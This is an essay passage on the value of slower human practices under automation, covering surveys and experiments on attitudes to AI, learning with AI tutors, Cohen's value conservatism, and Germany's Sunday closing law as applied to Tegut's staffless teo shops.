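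In the announcement of his Heterodox Academy talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, argues that moralisation makes people ignore evidence, forgo benefits and treat an empirical question as settled. He has a point about some opponents, since the preprint found that people who moralise AI typically defend their opposition in practical terms. If someone says she objects to AI because it makes mistakes, but objects just as much when it stops making them, she hasn't given her real reason.

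But not every objection is an empirical claim. A woman who refuses to sell her vote won't reconsider for a good price, and that doesn't mean she is ignoring evidence. The earlier objection to machine judges, that a defendant has a right to a human one, is of the same kind. Asking people whether proof of benefit would change their minds therefore can't distinguish a considered principle from stubbornness. According to Inzlicht's introduction, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is.

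Inzlicht's better evidence is that opposition to AI seems to be one general attitude. People who oppose AI art also tend to oppose AI legal tools and companions, even though concern for defendants' rights gives no reason to oppose AI art. This is compatible with the wide gap that Friis and Riley found between clergy and file clerks if some people are generally warier of AI than others, but wary and less wary people rank its uses in a similar order. A pluralist can defend the ranking much more easily than the general wariness, because the ranking at least depends on what each job involves.

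### What people pay for

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay extra for creative work made by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked identical paintings less, and found them less beautiful and profound, when they were labelled as machine-made. Researchers at Columbia Business School, who ran label experiments with 28 images, suggest that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI art.

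But people give up nothing when they answer a survey or rate a story. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. Participants rated the story lower under the AI label, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in the time participants spent reading or in the money and work they were willing to give. Almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by an AI, according to the researchers' article on WordDisk.

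Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market to test this preference. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI made other games without a human designer. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play each game instead of a plain black-and-white version. A random price decided whether they bought the game, so they had no reason to misstate their limit. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by 180 creative professionals also earned less than the AI's.

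Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-made ones, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Conlon and Schwardmann accurately conclude that they found no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made products, but the estimate is imprecise. Based on the reported figures, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 6 cents, so the human label might have added a few cents, or a minority of buyers might have cared a lot about it. It is more certain that any value the label added was too small to overcome the AI's lead.

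About 81 per cent of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games. At the start of a design task, they would have paid 41 cents on average to do it rather than skip it, partly because they hoped to earn money from buyers. Still, if people enjoy making something, part of the value of human production goes to the maker, and a buyer's willingness to pay doesn't include it. Conlon and Schwardmann note that GDP wouldn't record the loss of that value either.

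These results may not apply to services, where customers deal with the person directly, because people who buy a one-minute game don't meet its designer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studies a situation a little closer to a service. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, and neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. But talking to a stranger on a research platform is very different from talking to a priest or a therapist, so these experiments leave open whether people would pay for a human in the jobs at the top of Friis and Riley's scale.

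The gap between what people say and what they buy also does not necessarily mean they are insincere. Friis and Riley asked which occupations people would support automating, and a person can want society to keep human judges without wanting to pay extra for one at her own hearing. The experiments mainly undermine the narrower claim that creative workers can rely on buyers to pay more for work labelled "human-made".

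### Whose tastes count after adoption

These findings describe tastes at one moment, and tastes may change once a machine is in use. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available, as when Aesop's fox decides the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it, though the correlation was modest, at 0.22. People were also more accepting of a particular use if they had experience of it, even for organisational uses they may not have chosen. Comparisons between uses showed much stronger correlations, of about 0.7, between people's experience of a use and how acceptable they found it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which people adopt what they accept and then accept it more. A single survey can't establish this, because people who already approve of AI may use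 it more. If the loop exists, it fits Evgeny Morozov's view that technology helps form the values by which people judge it.

Suppose that Anna's provider replaces the person with the machine. Two years later she values the machine at 30 instead of 20, and the personal service at 35 instead of 45, while the costs are still 10 and 30. The switch was a mistake by her old tastes, under which the person gave her a surplus of 15 and the machine 10, but a success by her new ones, under which the person would give her 5 and the machine 20. If the provider had kept the person, her tastes might never have changed, and she would have approved of that decision too. Since she would favour whichever arrangement she had, the provider can't use her preferences to choose between them.

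One argument for counting the later tastes is that Anna now knows what the machine is like. Similarly, the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study expected their own games to earn more than the AI's, but reversed that forecast as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. Because they had learned something, it would be odd to give their earlier guess equal weight. We also have no reason to treat Anna's earlier tastes as purer, since she formed them when a person was the only option.

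However, a rule that counted only later tastes would let a provider justify almost any change by imposing it and waiting. Anna may value the personal service less because she has found that she doesn't need it. Or she may have stopped thinking about something she can't have, or lost the habit of talking to strangers and now find it tiring. Her lower valuation doesn't show which of these happened. Hardly anyone today misses switchboard operators, which is some evidence that replacing them was a good idea, but most people have never used one.

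Her later preference for the machine deserves more trust if she can still choose the person and doesn't. This is a reason to introduce a machine alongside the human service, or in some towns before others, so that people can compare two services they know. But keeping the ticket office open at its old price for its last 100 customers would take a subsidy of 2,000 a week. That may be worth paying for a year if the staff would be hard to replace, but probably isn't if the office could reopen within a month.

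Moral objections need different treatment from expressions of taste. If people stop finding robot judges repugnant after twenty years of using them, they may have realised that their objection was a prejudice, or they may have become used to an injustice. Counting how many people changed their minds won't show which happened, so somebody would have to examine their original reasons for objecting.

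## Reasons for slower or costlier practices that prices miss

Some of a practice's value never shows up in what people buy, or even in what they say they like. Its defenders may say that the process is part of the benefit, that existing things have a claim to be kept, that variety teaches people how to live, or that slowness prevents harm. People often treat these arguments as one, but each needs different evidence, and each can be an excuse for keeping something useless.

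### When the process is part of the good

A woman loses her disability benefit and appeals. A program could read her file and decide in a second, while a hearing officer would spend an hour listening to her and cost far more. Even if the two were equally accurate, many people would think she gets less from the program. At a hearing she can answer the case against her in front of someone who has the power to change the decision. If that is part of what makes a decision fair, replacing the hearing with the program would make the decision less fair, but the agency's accounts would show only the money saved.

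*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) examines digital systems that engineers made slow or wasteful on purpose. One example is IEX, an American stock exchange that sends all communication with traders through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box the size of a shoebox. The cable adds a delay of 350 microseconds, which is enough to weaken some high-frequency trading tactics. In the paper's account, the exchange solves both a basic problem, passing orders and prices back and forth, and an enhanced problem, doing so in a fair market. The cable is pure waste for the basic problem but helps solve the enhanced one.

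A machine can check whether a system has solved the basic problem, but success at the enhanced problem depends on human judgement, values or discretion. Ohm and Frankle therefore don't count a large car that burns extra fuel to carry extra cargo as an example of desirable inefficiency, because it is an ordinary trade-off between two things that anyone can measure.

An economist could rightly call IEX an efficient solution to the second problem, as Le Grand would presumably agree. Ohm and Frankle expect this objection and reply that they use "inefficient" as a computer scientist would. The two problems are still worth separating because cost comparisons usually price only the basic one. A program that decides appeals accurately has solved "get the decision right", but not "get the decision right after hearing the person appealing".

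Nobody would miss the cable if IEX found an instant way to stop unfair trading, but the woman would still want a hearing even if a program guaranteed the correct result.

Effort in learning can be valuable both as a means to a skill and as part of what makes the result worth having. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue in *Against frictionless AI* that friction, meaning difficulty in pursuing a goal, helps people learn and makes the result mean more to them. In research they cite, people asked for as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose by ChatGPT. An experiment can test whether friction helps people learn a skill.

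Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). One group practised mathematics with only their books and notes. A second group had a chat assistant built on GPT-4 that would answer any question, and a third had a version that teachers had set up to give hints but not answers. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the open assistant than with notes alone, and 127 per cent higher with the hinting tutor. All the pupils then took an exam without help. Those who had used the open assistant scored 17 per cent lower than the notes group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the notes group.

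The study covered one school and one subject, with a model that is now old. Despite their strong practice scores, pupils with the hinting tutor ended up no better at mathematics than pupils with notes. But the pupils with the open assistant didn't realise that they had learned less, which helps to explain why people will happily pay for a tool that teaches them less, and why sales are a poor guide to how well a tool teaches. According to *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, people tend to overestimate their mastery when learning feels easy.

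The same argument could be made against washing machines and spellcheckers, which also remove effort and which hardly anyone wants to give up. Zohar and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. One is that AI targets intellectual and creative work, but photography did something similar to portrait painters, and few people now regret it. Their better reply is that AI can remove nearly all the effort, including the part that did some good. They describe the relationship between effort and meaning as an inverted U, in which a moderate amount of effort helps and too much overwhelms. *Contemporary pedagogy?* adds that a difficulty stops being desirable when learners lack the skills to respond to it. The benefits of struggle therefore don't justify giving pupils a baffling textbook.

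One way to test a reason for keeping a slower process is to ask what the person who goes through it would lose if she got the same result without it. A student who hands in an AI-written essay misses out on the ability the essay was meant to build, and her teacher can confirm this by having her write without AI. An experienced editor may lose nothing, and Zohar and colleagues accept that people who already have the skills can use AI to save time. The woman with the appeal would lose a chance to change somebody's mind, unless the officer refuses everyone however well they argue. She would lose nothing by skipping a twelve-page form that asks for her address four times.

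### The claim of what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. Cohen was a socialist, and the conservatism he had in mind concerns things worth cherishing, not low taxes or old hierarchies. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his central example, a person who happily replaces a fine statue with a slightly better one when making the new statue requires destroying the old. The argument runs roughly as follows:

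1. Some existing things are valuable in themselves, apart from their consequences.
2. Someone who makes the swap without regret cares only about how much beauty there is, and not about the statue.
3. He therefore treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", which is the wrong way to treat a thing that is valuable in itself.
4. So there is a reason to keep existing valuable things, even when a somewhat better replacement is available.

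Cohen recognised two further reasons for the bias. A thing may have personal value because of its connection to someone, as a wedding ring does, and people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

For example, a company might offer to replace the centuries-old weekly market in Maya's town with automated lockers that would bring fresher food to more people at a lower price. Part of the market's value lies in its being this particular market, but the stallholders can't charge for that, so the market's accounts leave it out. By Cohen's argument, the lockers would have to be more than slightly better than the market to justify replacing it.

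According to Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, the gain from replacing something must exceed that thing's particular value. If the market is worth 100 for its ordinary merits and another 15 for being the particular thing it is, lockers should replace it if they are worth 118 but not if they are worth 110. This rule doesn't give a usable threshold, because nobody knows how to work out the 15. Bader asks whether particular value should grow with ordinary value, and if so how fast, but Cohen's theory doesn't settle that.

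The formula also makes the right choice depend on the order of events. Suppose one scheme is worth 108 and another 118, and either would gain a particular value of 15 once it existed. The town should choose the second. But if it wrongly chooses the first, that scheme is then worth 123, so the town should keep it rather than switch to one worth 118. Bader finds this strange, and suggests that existing things may have a status that people should respect, rather than extra value. A pluralist may welcome that, since Cohen's version requires measuring particular and ordinary value on a common scale. But a status is even less useful to the council in deciding when the lockers are good enough.

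Nebel disputes the step from 3 to 4. If you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquire another of hers that you value in the same way and just as much, you may have little to regret, even if you care about the dresses for their own sake. Nor does everything valuable call for preservation. We have no reason, for example, to keep a lovely sandcastle standing for ever.

His objection about restoration matters more for automation. If All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, became a Christian rock label and could change back the next day, Cohen would surely want it to. Yet Cohen's principle gives a reason only to keep valuable things that exist now, not to bring back what they replaced. So once the lockers have replaced the market, the principle supports keeping the lockers.

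Other philosophers have tried to explain the bias differently. Samuel Scheffler attributes it to the attachment people already have to things they value, which they can't yet have to a replacement they have never known. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points to the pain of breaking attachments, which people also form to things of fairly neutral value. This explanation comes closest to giving the council a threshold, since the lockers would have to be better by enough to outweigh the distress of people attached to the market. The reason to keep the market would also be temporary, because a generation that grew up with lockers would feel no such distress.

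Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that many cases like Cohen's can be explained without a special bias. If historical significance is a source of value, a new market has less of that value than the old one it replaces, so it is a worse replacement than it seemed. For practices with a long history, this is probably the safest way to defend Cohen's conclusion.

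But families who could have bought cheaper food would pay part of the cost of keeping the market. Cohen admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste". Repeating such choices across a whole economy might leave everyone poorer, including those who cherish the old things.

One test is whether the market's defenders would accept an exact copy, built by the council with new stalls and new traders. If they would, they value what the market does, and should compare that with what the lockers do. If they wouldn't, they should be able to say what the copy lacks, such as eight centuries of history or the people they know there. Their past conduct is also evidence of what they value. A landlord who let the stalls rot for twenty years, and cited their heritage only when a competitor applied for planning permission, is making an excuse.

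### Variety as a source of knowledge

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and official, argued in the 1790s that people develop fully only if they have freedom and a variety of situations. John Stuart Mill, who took the epigraph of *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt, added that nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best. He concluded that a society needs "experiments of living", in which people try unusual lives and others can see how they turn out. Mill's argument extends the benefit Humboldt saw in variety from the person who lives an unusual life to neighbours who would never live that way themselves.

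If Maya's town keeps its school while the next town adopts the AI tutoring scheme, everyone will be able to compare the two towns' children ten years later, but only Maya's town pays the extra cost of the school. If every town adopts the scheme because it is cheaper per pupil, and it leaves children less able to argue or make friends, people may struggle to tell whether the scheme or something else is to blame.

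The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, that it is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect it. That is a good reason to distrust a single system that decides for every town. But Hayek's solution was the price system, which he admired because it lets people act on knowledge they don't have. His argument therefore also challenges anyone who wants to protect a practice that people's own choices in a market would end. The best answer is probably that a price can reflect what people know about the available options, but not what they would have learned from an option that has disappeared.

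*The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of research on collective problem solving, which suggests that groups reach better solutions to many kinds of problem when different solutions persist for longer before the group agrees. Reduced contact between members can preserve this diversity, as can a reluctance to change course without substantial evidence. However, these problems generally have better and worse answers, and a pluralist doubts that ways of life can all be scored that way.

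In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested whether language models make people's writing more alike. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue. With the suggestions, the two groups' writing became more similar, mainly because the Indian participants moved towards American styles. The AI tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. The Indian participants also gained less speed from the suggestions than the Americans did, even though their writing changed more.

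Choosing a different company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. The answers fell into two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Both results concern what people or models write, not how people live. An Indian writer who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali can still celebrate it as before. Autocomplete is also an unusually intrusive kind of help. AI may even make some experiments cheaper, for example by letting a tiny school offer ancient Greek. The findings are more worrying if people take advice from the same few models about careers, marriage and raising children, because the models would then influence how people live as well as how they describe it.

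A harder problem for the argument is that the children in Maya's school didn't choose it, whereas Mill was thinking of adults who choose an unusual life for themselves. If the school turns out to be the worse option, the next town will have learned something, but these children will have had a worse education. Variety alone also doesn't produce knowledge, since a hundred towns could run a hundred kinds of school for decades and learn nothing if nobody recorded what happened.

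Because a real experiment can fail, people who defend a practice as an experiment should be able to say who else could learn from it, what they are watching for, and what result would persuade them to give it up. If no result would, they may still have a good reason to keep the practice, but they can't defend it as an experiment. Once the evidence is in, this argument supports keeping an option that did worse only if circumstances might change or if it still suits some people better. Keeping a few examples may be enough for that, so the argument rarely justifies keeping a costly practice everywhere.

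### Slowness that prevents harm

A hospital keeps some spare beds at a cost of 100,000 a year. Nobody needs them in nine years out of ten, so a manager who looks at one year's figures will see waste. In the tenth year there is an epidemic, and the beds prevent 2 million worth of damage. They cost only 1 million over the decade, so even a monist who counted nothing but money would keep them.

This argument is about efficiency over a longer period, or across more people, than the usual measure covers, so it does not depend on value pluralism. Prices miss the benefit of a slower or costlier practice when the harm it prevents is rare or falls on someone other than the buyer. Some people defend Sunday rest this way, by pointing to the exhaustion of workers who never stop, but others see a shared day off as good in itself.

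Garland and colleagues apply the argument to social media, where companies try to make posting and sharing effortless. They begin with speed humps on roads, which one American study associated with 53 to 60 per cent lower odds of injury or death among children struck by cars. They then ask whether "digital speed humps" could similarly reduce harm online.

Some users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, were reporting people as suspicious because of their race. In 2016 the company replaced a blank text box with a series of questions. Users who described someone's appearance had to include details such as hair and clothing, and couldn't continue if they gave only a race. Nextdoor reported that racial profiling fell by 75 per cent. The number of users who abandoned their reports rose by 50 per cent.

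The company never published the study, though journalists covered it and former employees confirmed it to Garland and colleagues. Even if the numbers are accurate, they don't show how many of the abandoned reports described real burglars. Some of the abandonment was presumably intended, since someone with nothing to report except a stranger's race should give up. But a benefits office that wanted to spend less could also make its form longer and count a rise in abandonment as a success.

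The wider evidence is mixed. In experiments, a prompt to think about accuracy made people less likely to say they would share false headlines. Community Notes, which attach users' corrections to posts, greatly reduced sharing by individuals but came too late to have much effect on how far the posts spread. According to Garland and colleagues, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that pauses and quizzes reduced the amount of sharing but barely improved its quality unless they also taught users the platform's standards. Jahn and colleagues propose a field experiment with real users.

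Garland and colleagues put more hope in changes to the whole system, such as WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages. They may be right, but their evidence for limiting forwarding and resharing comes largely from models of how messages spread. They also cite a study of Facebook's policy of reducing the reach of groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. Engagement per post in those groups fell by 16 to 31 per cent, but the groups kept posting low-quality links much as before.

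Friction also burdens people who were doing no harm, and it tends to burden those with the least time most. In *Why We Need Friction*, Cooperman (2026) praises pencils, loose tea and library stacks, but not the "sludge" of long queues and endless forms. A government that decided slowness was healthy would probably produce more sludge than worthwhile friction. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) calls for laws that require friction online because removing it has hidden social harms. Friction has hidden harms too, and regulators would have to count both.

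Regulators can often adjust a delay after seeing its effects, which they can't do with an outright ban. Ohm and Frankle suggest delaying face-recognition results by perhaps an hour, so that a predator at a playground couldn't identify a child on the spot and use the information to win her trust. If an hour proved too long or too short, the regulator could change it. Even with the delay, a predator might photograph the child and return the next day.

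Anyone who defends a slower practice on these grounds should name the harm it prevents, estimate how often that harm would happen, and accept a faster method that prevents it equally well. The hospital's beds are worth their cost if epidemics come every ten years. If they came every thirty, the beds would cost 3 million to prevent 2 million of damage, and the hospital should close them unless it had another reason to keep them.

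## Automated shops and the German Sunday

Some practices survive only if nearly everyone keeps them. A town can't have a quiet Sunday if half its shops are open, yet each shopkeeper may have a reason to open even if all of them would rather keep the custom. German law deals with this by closing most shops on Sundays. Automated shops have made people ask what that law is for, since nobody has to stand behind the counter.

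### Why each shop wants to open

Suppose a town has two shops, A and B, which earn these weekly profits:

| | B closes on Sunday | B opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| A closes on Sunday | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 13 |
| A opens on Sunday | A 13, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

If shop B closes on Sunday, shop A earns 13 by opening and 10 by closing. If B opens, A earns 9 by opening and 7 by closing. A therefore earns more by opening whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both open, and each earns 9 instead of the 10 it would earn if both closed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay closed won't help much, because each shop gains by breaking it, but under a law that closes both, each earns 10.

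The figures could arise as follows. Opening costs a shop 2, mostly in wages, and Sunday trade brings in 2 of new business. A shop that opens alone gets all the new business and takes 3 from its closed rival, so it earns 10 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 13. If both open, they share the new business and each earns 10 + 1 − 2 = 9.

The game explains why the custom would collapse without a law, but it doesn't show that the custom is worth keeping. It leaves out the customers, who might gain more from Sunday shopping than the 2 the shops lose between them, and the staff, who might lose more than the customers gain.

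### What the constitution protects

Article 139 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919 protects Sundays and public holidays as days of rest from work and of "spiritual elevation". Germany's present constitution, the Basic Law, incorporates the article, as Laura Schmerkotte explains in a post for the Law Library of Congress. The article had both religious and secular aims from the start. The lawyer Johannes Jäger recounts the 1919 debate in Hessischer Landtag's *Stellungnahmen der Anzuhörenden zur mündlichen Anhörung* (2024), a collection of statements to the state parliament of Hesse. The deputy who presented the article said it protected Christian tradition, individual freedom and the social equality of all classes.

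Since 2006 the German states have been able to set their own shop hours, though Bavaria kept the old federal rules until 2025. Hesse lets shops open round the clock from Monday to Saturday but closes most of them on Sunday. On 1 December 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Berlin's shop law was partly unconstitutional because it allowed Sunday opening too freely. Under the ruling, which the Catholic bishops' office in Hesse quotes in a statement to the state parliament, Sunday is in principle a day of rest for everyone, and an exception must serve a legal interest of equal or higher rank. Neither a shop's wish for more sales nor a customer's everyday wish to shop is enough on its own.

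The court connected Sunday with human dignity because the day limits thinking in terms of economic benefit. This is close to value pluralism in legal form. The judges ruled that some kinds of reason can justify an exception and others can't, however large the sums involved, rather than putting a price on Sunday and comparing it with lost sales.

German judges also distinguish work done "for Sunday", which helps people enjoy the day, as in restaurants and hotels, from work done "despite Sunday", as in hospitals. A grocery shop doesn't fit easily into either category. Petrol stations may open to supply travellers, but Jäger questions whether travellers need to buy frozen pizza there.

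### The ruling on Tegut's shops

The supermarket chain Tegut, based in Fulda, Hesse, began running small automated shops called "teo" in about 2020. They have around 50 square metres of floor space and no sales staff. Tegut's managing director, Thomas Gutberlet, said the shops made 25 to 30 per cent of their sales on Sundays, which means they sold at least twice as much on a Sunday as on an average weekday.

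Part of that difference presumably exists because other shops are closed. Tegut was like the shop that earns 13, and would probably lose some of its Sunday trade if every supermarket could open.

Verdi, the service workers' union, objected to Sunday opening even though no shop assistant had to work. According to *A German law protecting Sundays is forcing a supermarket chain to close* (Prakash, 2024), the union wanted a day free of shopping as well as work. On 22 December 2023 the Hesse administrative court in Kassel ruled against the company, so the teo shops had to close on Sundays. The court held that a shop is still a shop if customers don't meet a salesperson, and that the Sunday rule protects all of society, not only shop workers.

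Thomas Stäb of Tegut's management board called the decision "entirely grotesque" because he saw the shops as walk-in vending machines. Jan Büchel, an economist at the German Economic Institute, told Prakash that the law was meant to let people rest. He argued that if technology can sell them groceries without others having to work for hours, the country should use it.

Jäger makes a stronger legal case against the court. The federal shop-closing law of 1956 was written to protect employees, and in 2003 the federal legislature exempted ordinary vending machines because they raised no such problem. But the Kassel court had taken its broader view long before teo existed, ruling in 1993 against the Sunday opening of a launderette with 18 automatic machines. In 2007 Bavaria's highest administrative court allowed automated video rental on Sundays, but a year later its counterpart in Baden-Württemberg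 took the opposite view.

### Hesse changes the law

In May 2024 three parties in the Hesse parliament proposed an exemption for fully automated shops that had up to 120 square metres of sales space and sold only everyday goods. The teo shops were less than half that size, so the limit left plenty of room for growth. The employers' association wanted no limit on size or goods.

Rural councils were the exemption's most persuasive supporters. The village of Rasdorf argued that without Sunday trade such shops would hardly survive anywhere in the countryside. Older people who could no longer drive would then lose a shop they used all week, as would nurses and carers who shop when their shifts allow. REWE, a rival chain testing similar shops, said Sunday takings made up for low weekday sales in places with little spending power.

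The Catholic bishops' office accepted this argument, with conditions. It would allow Sunday opening only in rural areas without a supermarket nearby, and only if no staff, including security guards, worked on Sundays. Staff would have to leave spilled goods and broken scanners until Monday. The Protestant churches opposed the bill. They doubted that a shop could run without anyone on call, and argued that customers and their traffic would disturb Sundays even without staff.

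Verdi replied to the rural case that Hesse already permitted 144 hours of shopping from Monday to Saturday, and that most teo shops were in busier places with many other grocers. The trade union federation DGB added that if so much of the trade came on Sundays, people must have enough places to shop during the week. Tegut partly supports the unions' argument by describing Sunday purchases as occasional ones that supplement the main shop. But a village shop can depend on such purchases and still be the only one a pensioner can reach on foot, so both sides may be right about different shops.

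The bill's sponsors also claimed that small Sunday errands would help older people meet their neighbours. Verdi answered that clubs and cultural events do this better than brief eye contact at the door of an automated shop. That is surely true of most Sundays, although clubs don't replace shops as a place to buy food.

The parliament passed the exemption in 2024. Tegut's 25 shops in Hesse, which had been closed on Sundays since January, could then reopen, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Teo-Minimarkets in Hessen open again on Sundays*.

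The DGB complained that Tegut had knowingly risked breaking the law to change it. Gutberlet had said in an interview that the company knew from the start that lawyers might not accept its view of the shops as vending machines. This resembles the earlier problem of a provider who imposes a change and waits for people to like it. Many small councils passed resolutions in favour of Sunday opening only after the court had threatened existing shops. But their residents also knew by then what the shops were like, so their support deserves some weight.

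### What has happened since

Hesse's exemption for automated shops didn't free other shops from Sunday closing rules. A Hessischer Landtag document (2026) repeats that neither shops' interest in sales nor customers' ordinary wish to shop is enough to justify Sunday opening.

In 2025 Bavaria went further than Hesse. Its automated shops may be as large as 150 square metres and can in principle sell a full range of goods. Municipalities set their Sunday hours, which should total at least eight, according to Abendzeitung's *Ärger ums Ladenschlussgesetz in Bayern*. In January 2026 seven people from unions and church groups challenged the law at the Bavarian Constitutional Court. One of them, the Protestant pastor Peter Lysy, also objects to "hybrid" shops, where a retailer runs a separate part of an ordinary shop without staff. He told the Protestant news agency epd that the case could take up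 to two years, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Sonntagsallianz klagt gegen bayerisches Ladenschlussgesetz*.

Verdi took its own complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court in July 2026. Bavaria's labour minister, Ulrike Scharf, defended the law as a balanced compromise, according to dpa-AFX's *Verdi klagt in Karlsruhe gegen Ladenschlussgesetz in Bayern* (2026). A ruling could matter beyond Bavaria, since Hesse's exemption is subject to the same Basic Law.

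Tegut's Swiss owner, Migros Zürich, announced in March 2026 that it would sell the whole chain. In September the German competition authority approved the sale of 178 Tegut supermarkets and 41 teo shops to Edeka, one of four groups that together make more than 90 per cent of the country's grocery sales, as mobiFlip's *Edeka darf Tegut übernehmen, aber das Kartellamt zieht eine Grenze* reports. The sale is little evidence of whether the teo shops were profitable, because Migros was selling everything.

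Another 36 Tegut sites, mostly rural, are going to Tante Enso. According to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, Tante Enso's shops have staff for part of their opening hours, and customers use a card to get in the rest of the time. This is some evidence that a village shop can use both staff and automation.

### What remains when nobody works

The simplest reason for closing shops on Sundays is to protect shop workers, and that reason is much weaker when the shops are automated. Some hidden work may remain, and Verdi expects automated shops to need more Sunday staff as they multiply. It points to theft, citing a police spokesman in Darmstadt who said that these shops already accounted for 14 per cent of shoplifting. But if one technician were on call for all 25 Hessian shops, only one person would lose their Sunday, compared with at least 25 if the shops were staffed. The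 bishops' conditions would rule out even the technician's Sunday work, and an inspector could check whether a shop met them.

A second reason is that people need to be free at the same time. Suppose four friends each get one random day off a week. On average, all four will have the same day off in one week out of 343, or about once every six and a half years. An individual right to rest doesn't solve this problem, so the day off has to be a common one. But a staffless shop doesn't take away anyone's day off, and a customer who spends ten minutes buying eggs can still meet her friends.

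Automation also weakens the shopkeepers' own reason for closing together. If it cuts the cost of Sunday opening in the game from 2 to 0.5, two automated shops earn 10.5 each when both open and 10 each when both close, so they no longer need a law to protect them from each other.

The danger is greater when only one shop is automated. Suppose shop A has no staff and may open on Sundays, while shop B has staff and must close. B's profit falls from 10 to 7. Before the exemption, B had a reason to support the closing law, because it would earn only 9 if both shops opened. Now B would earn more if both opened, so it has a reason to campaign for repeal. If it succeeds, its employees will be working on Sundays.

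The DGB expected the automated shops to take trade from kiosks, bakeries and petrol stations, though it gave no figures, and expected legislators then to relax the size limit and the rules for competitors. Bavaria's larger limit fits that prediction, as does the federal debate in July 2026. n-tv's *Bundestags-Wirtschaftsausschuss wirbt für mehr Sonntagsöffnungen im Handel* (2026) reported that bakeries and libraries would soon be free to open longer on Sundays, and that other retailers felt disadvantaged. However, those retailers pointed to online shops, which never close, so there would be pressure to relax the rules even without teo.

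The Kassel court's reason, that Sunday should feel different from other days, applies as much to automated shops as to staffed ones, because a street full of shoppers is equally busy whether people or scanners take the money. How much this matters depends on the number and size of the shops. Sunday in Hesse has stayed different despite petrol stations and station kiosks, and probably would despite a 50-square-metre shop at the edge of a village, but it might not if every high street had a large automated supermarket. The public character of the day therefore justifies limits on size, number and location much better than it justifies closing every automated shop.

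Public opinion doesn't settle how strict those limits should be. Schmerkotte cites an online survey in which about 74 per cent opposed Sunday opening, whereas taz's *Streitthema im Einzelhandel* (2026) describes Germans as divided. People who oppose Sunday opening in general may also not object to shops without staff. Someone can support the closing law and use a teo on Sunday without hypocrisy, since they may prefer a town where everything is shut but still buy milk in one where it isn't.

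### Who gains and who loses

People who aren't Christian can enjoy a common day off as much as anyone, and the Constitutional Court's idea of spiritual elevation doesn't require religious belief. But the state has chosen the Christian day. A Muslim who wants to attend Friday prayers may have to arrange it around work. In Bavaria, ordinary shops close by eight in the evening. In midsummer the Sabbath ends after that on Saturday, so a Jewish family that keeps it can't use these shops between Friday evening and Monday. An automated shop would help this family and do little harm to its neighbours. Moving the common day would shift the inconvenience to a larger group of people.

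Shift workers get less from a shared day of rest, because many of them work through it so that others can enjoy it. A nurse who finishes at ten on a Saturday night may have a legal right to shop in Hesse at that hour, but she can't use it if her local supermarket has shut. An automated teo shop that is open all week matters more to her than Sunday opening itself, but the shop may need Sunday trade to stay in business.

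People without cars gain most from an automated shop if it is in a village that has no other grocer. They gain little from one near a city supermarket, and they could lose out if it takes so much trade from a bakery that the bakery closes. Some may not be able to use the shop, since REWE's version admits only customers with a bank or credit card and doesn't take cash. The bishops' rural restriction would limit the exemption to the places with the best claim to it. Its main drawback is that it would exclude busy urban sites, whose profits might help a chain keep its quieter shops open.

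## The case for removing inefficiencies

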